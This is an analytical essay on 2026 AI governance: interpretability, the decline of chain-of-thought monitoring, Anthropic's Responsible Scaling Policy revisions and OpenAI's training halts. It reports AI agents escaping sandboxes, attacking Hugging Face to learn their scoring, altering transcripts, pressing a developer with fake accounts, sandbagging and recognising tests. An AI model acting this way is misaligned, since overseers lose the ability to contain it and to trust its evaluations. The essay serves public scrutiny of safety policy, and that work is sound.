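Supporters of a deployment gate can reply that it need not wait for complete understanding. The gate could require a company to repeat its safety tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, and to withhold the model if serious misbehaviour appeared. Anthropic showed with Sonnet 4.5 that such tests were already possible. A company could meet this requirement without fully explaining the mechanism, because it would demand only better predictions. However, the tests would not establish a firm limit on the worst the model could do.

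Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept a rule like this, because their preferred approach also reads a model's internal activity. Nanda's position is harder to use in support of such a rule. If researchers can't reliably detect deception by any method, a scan that finds none shouldn't reassure anyone very much, but that is no reason to release the model without a scan. Whether the company should then wait depends on who bears the burden of proof and how much harm a deceptive model could do.

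The tools are also improving. Anthropic's researchers have introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which picks out concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a version that more reliably recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But in January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al.) still listed monitoring and auditing among the field's unsolved problems. Meanwhile, developers had come to rely on a much easier source of evidence.

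### Written reasoning as evidence

Developers can check a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of trouble. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described this check as useful but imperfect, and warned that developers might lose the ability to do it.

A good deal of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading models' written reasoning, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the policy institute IAPS. The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in also depended on it. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and finds no sign in their reports that anyone examined the main model's internals. The investigators could not question that model afterwards. They also found that agents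 had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI said its monitoring of written reasoning, which was not running, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach.

The evidence about this check was encouraging for a while. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling what their reasoning showed. By November the company expected the check to weaken. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make reasoning harder to monitor. Better pretraining and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out the steps. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the use of text written by other models could improve their ability to control what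 they wrote.

The link with pretraining matters most, because better pretraining is one of the main ways to make a model more capable. Researchers often report pretraining loss as *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely words. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that as perplexity falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning. If so, even a careful developer can't keep all the evidence that written reasoning provides without giving up some progress in capability.

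The UK's AISI has found in its own tests that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In May 2026, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways in which people could lose their present means of oversight. AISI judged that newer methods were not mature enough to make up for the loss. In December it reported its test results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they anticipated.

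The Chinese news site ifeng reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. It also reports that researchers told models to try to leave simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total (0.36 × 0.45).

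These results show what models can do when researchers instruct them to, but not how often they would do it in ordinary use. The researchers tested a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Models still struggled to keep specified content out of very long stretches of reasoning. The institute concludes that monitoring remains useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

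### When stronger models are harder to understand

Anthropic has changed its interpretability research partly in response to this trend. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but over the past year it has given more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its aims include catching misaligned reasoning that a model never writes down and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes direct inspection of activations more urgent.

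The change is compatible with Amodei's goal for 2027, since researchers can detect a problem without explaining the whole model. But 新浪网's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, reports that Anthropic does not yet consider these methods reliable enough to serve as a main defence. They can still catch some things that other monitoring misses. For now, the older source of evidence is weakening before its replacement is ready.

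Each new frontier model is a different object, and researchers may understand it less well than the one before. This complicates the waiting argument, which usually assumes that people understand more as time passes. That assumption holds if the model stays the same, because researchers can go on studying it. But a developer could meet an interpretability condition with one model and fail it with the next, even though its research had improved in the meantime. If companies keep training stronger models during the wait, the condition may be further from being met at the end than at the beginning. For this reason, some of the limits on training that people proposed in 2026 are tied to understanding.

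An alternative is to require developers to preserve the understanding they already have. In *Suspicious Minds* (2026), the legal scholar Christoph Winter argues that advances in capability must not make AI harder to scrutinise. In *Red Alert* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected on similar grounds to a technique OpenAI was reportedly trying, which would make less of a model's thinking visible.

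Such a rule would be easier to check than one requiring that someone understand a model well enough, because an evaluator could run the same monitoring tests on a new model and its predecessor and compare the results. It would also be hard to meet. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and ifeng reports that Google acknowledged a similar decline in Gemini 4 Argon. Both models would have failed a rule that allowed no decline. If better pretraining generally has this effect, many of their successors would fail it too, unless researchers learn to read activations well enough to compensate.

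## Capability thresholds: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

A developer can make progress depend on having safeguards rather than on being able to explain the model. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen its protections as its models gained dangerous abilities, and to stop scaling if the protections were not ready. No company had published such a framework before, and eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times, and in February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop scaling.

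### The 2023 design

The original policy worked in four steps:

1. *Name a dangerous ability.* One example was giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.
2. *Set a test for it.* Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months.
3. *Tie a safeguard to the ability.* Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its models in 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model with the dangerous ability would need ASL-3, which meant stronger protection against misuse and theft.
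4. *Stop if the safeguard is not ready.* Anthropic promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the level in question. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the passage.

The levels are similar to the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and the principle to the one from Asilomar, where biologists matched containment to estimated risk.

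The policy turns "understand first" into a conditional rule. A developer can keep scaling without explaining how its model works, as long as tests show that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Once the model has that ability, the developer needs to limit the possible harm, which the safeguard is supposed to do. Because no developer has to pause before its model reaches that point, the rule avoids most of the drawbacks of a general halt.

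But the rule works only if the tests give warning before a model gains the dangerous ability. Anthropic originally wanted a sixfold buffer: a model that tested as safe should still be safe with six times as much effective compute. Effective compute could grow only fourfold before the next test, so the buffer left some room for error. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, explaining that its methods could not give confident predictions of that kind and that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer.

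Anthropic also left the later levels mostly undefined. It had promised to work out the tests for each new level by the time its models reached the level below. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, less than two months before it first applied ASL-3.

### Claude Opus 4 and the third level

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold, which was being able to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it had ruled this out for its earlier models and could not do so for Claude Opus 4. In one trial, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high when people drafted them with Claude Opus 4 as when they had only the internet.

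The new protections included classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic also tightened its control over the model's weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to run the model.

The decision put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to release the model without the extra safeguards. If Anthropic had required proof of danger before adding the safeguards, it could have released the model under ASL-2 on the same inconclusive evidence.

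A variation on the earlier example shows why this was reasonable. Suppose releasing a model has a payoff of 100 if the model is harmless and −500 if it is dangerous. A safeguard removes the danger but lowers the payoff by 10. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous.

- Releasing the model without the safeguard is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 500*p* = 100 − 600*p*.
- Releasing it with the safeguard is worth 90, so the safeguard is worthwhile if *p* exceeds 1/60, or about 1.7%.
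- If no safeguard exists, the alternative is to withhold the model, which is worth zero. That is the better choice only if *p* exceeds 1/6, or about 17%.

Uncertainty about a model's capabilities may be enough to justify a safeguard that is easy to adopt, but not enough to justify a halt. Anthropic could be cautious in May 2025 without halting because its safeguard was ready, so the decision did not show whether it would keep its promise to stop.

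The safeguard also has to work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on whether models of that period could help a novice in a laboratory came nine months after the decision. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use AI models, and the other could use the internet but not AI models. In a real laboratory between June and August 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material.

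Access to the AI models made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four people with access completed them (about 5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

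The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It also shows that a plan that looks good on paper may not help much in the lab. But it is weaker evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

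The threshold also concerned a somewhat different group. Anthropic was worried about people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who might use a model's advice better than a complete novice. A small increase in the success rate could also matter if many people tried, since a single success might be catastrophic.

This does not make Anthropic's May 2025 decision a mistake, because Anthropic could not have known the trial's result and needed only a modest chance of danger to justify using a safeguard it already had. The trial suggests that the chance of danger was lower than the planning exercise had implied, but it provides no evidence about later models.

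If Anthropic had held Claude Opus 4 back until the trial was published, it would have waited about nine months for an unclear answer about a model that its successors had already overtaken. Anthropic (2026) similarly described the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. So *q*, the chance that waiting reveals the truth, can be low even when researchers run the right experiment.

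### Version 3.0 and its predecessors

Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Up to version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Competitors' conduct | Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic recommends stronger safeguards to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone |
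| Future safeguards | Safety levels up to two steps beyond current models | A "strong argument" for safety at the next threshold, as an industry recommendation |
| Security | Protection against theft by states at a higher level | ASL-3 security remains, and protection against states becomes an industry recommendation |
| AI research | A threshold at automating an entry-level researcher, with a promise to show how Anthropic had reduced the risk of misalignment | A single, higher threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress, without that promise |
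| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals |

The first row matters most. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The conditions that replaced it stand in an appendix, and they apply only to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

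- *Anthropic is clearly ahead.* If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- *All its competitors are careful.* If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

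These conditions leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and one rival are both about to build a highly capable model, and the rival's safeguards are weak. Anthropic hasn't promised to delay in this case, because it isn't clearly ahead and not all its competitors are careful. Many people would want a developer to stop here more than in any other situation, but Anthropic thinks stopping would do little good because the careless rival would continue.

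The first condition also lets a competitor end the delay, so it could end without anyone having learned anything, as could the fixed-term pause proposed in FLI's 2023 letter. This protects Anthropic from waiting indefinitely, but it makes the length of the delay depend on how fast its rivals are moving rather than on how long the safety work takes.

Anthropic's third promise is to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could match it at a similar cost. Anthropic does not have to stop developing or releasing models in the meantime.

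Anthropic offers more openness in place of the old commitment. Its roadmap lists goals on which it will publicly grade itself, though they are not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical classifiers, and for that method to do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

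The risk reports appear every three to six months and cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They must explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board, must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from competitors' models.

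### Why Anthropic changed course

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had expected that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that could persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it found a "zone of ambiguity". Models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. US federal policy had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

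Anthropic's other reason was that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If Anthropic were bound by its old promise, it might therefore have to stop while less careful companies continued, and would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

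The case for version 3.0 depends mainly on competition. Ambiguity alone does not justify dropping the promise, because Anthropic had already handled it in May 2025 by applying the safeguard anyway. Ambiguity becomes a serious problem only when the safeguard is unavailable or so expensive that a company in doubt would have to stop.

Williams and Freund largely accept that case, although their first reaction was negative. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the existing exception for competitors, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last. Using the exception would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They also report Anthropic's concern that the burdens of crossing a threshold had given it a reason not to admit crossing one.

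Williams and Freund still think something is lost. A company that publishes a worrying report and then releases the model does not signal credibly that it thinks the danger is serious, as a pause would. Other companies may use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress in most cases. If competition is the real problem, they argue, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

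Mowshowitz accepts that the change was honest, and that Anthropic would have been wrong to pause merely because it had said it would. But he objects that people had relied on the promise. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalling that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz thinks the reversal will make future agreements harder, both between laboratories and with governments.

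He also points out that the word "competition" can obscure a change in the policy. The old exception let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic could then argue that it was adding little to an existing danger. Under the new policy, Anthropic may be the first to cross a threshold, in which case it might add a great deal to the danger.

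Williams and Freund are probably right that an honest policy is better than a promise Anthropic would have broken, but the old promise gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Now they have to rely mainly on its reports, which have been more useful than some critics expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to be sceptical of them, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

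OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks soon after Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and uses early warning tests to flag a model before it reaches one. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High-capability system without comparable safeguards, and Google stresses that its measures protect society fully only if other developers adopt them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy therefore moved the company closer to the other two on competition.

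### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's attempts to define when AI is speeding up AI research show how hard it is to write a usable threshold. The first policy used a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as its threshold. In 2024 Anthropic demoted that to a checkpoint and added a threshold for AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. The lower of the two was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

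In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both with a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

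Anthropic clarified that definition in April and revised it again in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The company now considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- It observes or expects twice the normal rate of progress, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

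Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with the growth rates from the earlier example of a two-year pause, where computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. At the doubled rate, the 81-fold gain in effective scale takes one year instead of two. This does not mean that researchers are twice as productive, since doubling research inputs need not double the output.

Version 3.4 also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. If AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors slowed it by as much, the threshold would not be met. The overall pace would be unchanged, and Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

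In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, under its latest definition, by 15 July. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. In Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in effective scale rather than 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

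On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

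By relying on a forecast, Anthropic avoided waiting for the trend to show up in finished models, when the research behind them would already have been done. It acknowledged that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, and that in the past it had recognised an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

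Meeting the threshold did not halt development. At this point, Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, to run ambitious security projects, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. It is also preparing a policy framework on the pace of development. It would have to delay only under one of the two conditions about competitors, and it would be hard to show clear evidence that no rival will soon reach the same point.

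### METR's verdict on the risk report

The quality of the risk reports matters more than it did under the old policy because so much now depends on them. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new estimate with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, that any severe misalignment that shows up everywhere would probably have been detected, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the remaining harm.

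METR published its review of that argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

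The review was fairly light. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals are, so the estimate of low risk can be right even though nobody understands those goals. But this reasoning gets weaker as models become more capable. Evidence that a model is weak will eventually stop applying to its successors, though good evidence of alignment might still apply. Under Anthropic's policy, the case for safety may rely heavily on limited abilities at first but will need other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

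METR has reached a similar split verdict more than once. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but doubted that they were still below the threshold. Whether Anthropic passes such a review depends on who bears the burden of proof. Evidence that is "far from adequate" fails if the company must demonstrate safety, but a best guess of low risk is enough for it to proceed if critics must demonstrate danger. Under the current policy, Anthropic's executives decide whether to proceed, and they chose to do so.

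### Models that recognise tests

A threshold is useful only if people can tell when a model has crossed it, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A model that detects a test can sandbag (deliberately underperform) and seem to be below the threshold, or behave well and seem safer than it is.

A test can provide much weaker evidence of alignment if models can recognise it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, and a test exposes 90% of misaligned models that don't recognise it. Misaligned models that do recognise it behave perfectly, as do all well-aligned models.

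- If no misaligned model recognises the test, a clean result reduces the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 1.1%.
- If 80% of them recognise it, a misaligned model has an 82% chance of passing, and a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8.4%.
- If all of them recognise it, the result tells the developer nothing.

A higher pass rate could therefore mean that training has improved the models or that they have become better at detecting tests. For example, in an evaluation by the UK's AISI, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models detected the evaluation.

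In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Researchers can sometimes suppress this recognition, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they first have to find it inside the model. More realistic tests also help, but a test realistic enough to fool a capable model may have to give it access to things it could really damage.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is less exposed to this problem because it depends partly on how fast the company's models are improving. A model can fail a test on purpose more easily than it can hide a doubling in the pace of a whole company's progress. But a developer can measure that pace only after the work is done. Testing a single model can give an earlier warning, though a model that recognises the test can prevent that warning by deliberately underperforming.

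## Training halts and proposed shared limits in 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, after its agents acted outside the limits it had set for them. During the same months, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits for all the main developers to share. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind, so these episodes are the best recent evidence of what a leading developer will wait for.

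### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first halt followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being told to, into Hugging Face's systems.

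METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. California sued the company in November. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the state alleges that the attack lasted more than two days and that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

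Nobody was hurt, and Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks agents with the same aims and greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by infecting computers and controlling them remotely, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The timing is his own guess. His reasoning resembles METR's conclusion that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited.

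### The first halt

OpenAI's second reason to slow down was cyber risk. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company was pausing some work and slowing Astra, its next model, because it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so doubt about whether a model had reached that threshold could justify stopping work as well as postponing a release. Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4, but did not have to stop because the extra safeguard was ready.

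OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, cites the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for concern. It describes work on securing the research environments, expanding the monitoring of models' written reasoning, and alignment research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the slowdown also affected the release of new models. The Associated Press later dated the halt to July, so some training may have stopped before OpenAI publicly explained why.

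By 11 September, OpenAI had launched Astra as GPT-6 Astra, within five weeks of the report that it was slowing the model. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Frontier training had also resumed by 20 September, since the next incident happened during a training run.

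The three areas of work show what OpenAI planned to do during the halt, but they don't set a condition for ending it. A company can expand its monitoring without reaching a level that anyone else could check. Outsiders could tell that OpenAI had resumed training, but not which result had led it to do so.

### The second halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent assigned to find information during training got past its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot outside the test environment. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. Human reviewers received it three minutes later and stepped in. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

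OpenAI announced a halt to internal development on 25 September. It stopped training and evaluating its latest models, and stopped running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models stayed online.

Other incidents had come to light that day. Condon (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the halt hours after disclosing that it was reviewing the behaviour of agents on federal websites over the summer. The agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The agency said the agents had seen only public information.

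OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition for ending the halt is loose, because it doesn't specify which safeguards the company needs or how confident it must be, and it lets OpenAI decide whether it has been met. Like the biologists at Asilomar, OpenAI made resuming work depend on limits, in this case on what the models can do, and it didn't require anybody to explain the models' behaviour.

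The company could not fully predict that behaviour either. Training had already penalised escapes of this kind, but the agent escaped anyway. OpenAI added controls at two independent layers, abandoned the training run, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on its task. Starting again gets rid of a faulty model but doesn't show why the penalty failed, so the same thing could happen in the new run.

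On 23 October, four weeks after announcing the halt, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment and discussed resuming frontier training. The company had moved training and evaluation into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The Rupture Brief reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September halt had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Since its products stayed on sale, OpenAI probably lost research time more than sales, though outsiders cannot easily measure the loss.

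### What OpenAI learned by stopping

The halts produced some useful knowledge. OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning was not running during the July attack, but in September its monitors caught the agent within minutes. Containment had improved less, and an agent got out only 33 days after the company described its work on securing the research environments. The second halt led OpenAI to test the barriers more extensively, using models it already had.

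This is a favourable case for waiting. OpenAI could keep attacking its own barriers while it trained nothing new, so *q*, the chance that waiting reveals the truth, was fairly high for whether a given environment could contain a given model. It was much lower for whether the next model would try to escape. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged, which suggests it did not think it had settled that question.

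Anthropic also slowed some of its work, although its policy no longer required it to. It reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real systems outside the test environment. 北京商报 reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training.

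### Amodei's plan for pacing

By then, leaders at both companies were calling for a more general slowdown. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, reported Pachocki's warning that laboratories might have to slow down as monitoring became less reliable and AI automated more research. At a staff meeting, Altman discussed the possibility of a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories, though Siddiqui noted that they might be hard to persuade.

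Amodei proposed pacing instead. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI had begun to accelerate the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what current agents might do. His September essay sets out three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
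2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements between competitors are legally difficult, so governments would have to support them.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

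The steps need not happen strictly in that order. Amodei considers the evaluators essential to the other steps, because competitors will not trust a promise to slow down unless somebody can check what the companies are doing internally.

Unlike a pause, pacing lets companies continue to train and release better models. They take longer over each one so that they can align it and build safeguards, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Companies can therefore keep learning from new models, which answers the objection that researchers need stronger models to make progress. But it's harder to tell when a company has broken the rule. Anyone with access can see whether a training run is under way, but people can disagree about whether a company took what Amodei calls "adequate time" over its last model.

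Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay, turned the plan into five principles for legislation:

- requirements to assess risk
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier of AI

Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly give outsiders better information. The speed limits would go further by restricting what companies may do. A legislature could pass the first three measures without deciding how fast AI should advance, and companies could comply with all three without slowing down.

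Amodei still opposes a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that a pause would deprive people of great benefits. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His position reverses the burden of proof in the 2025 statement on superintelligence, because he would have developers continue, but more slowly, unless evidence persuades them that they can't do so safely.

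### The White House Accord

The second step had a partial precedent by November. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, laboratories agreed to "establish standards and best practices" to improve the safety of their systems, in Altman's words, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). Amodei adds that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

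Neither promising to establish standards nor advocating a practice commits a company to a particular speed. The signatories would still decide what the standards contain, and a company could ignore the practice. Altman suggested that discussing common limits on training could advance the accord's aims, which implies that the limits had not yet been agreed.

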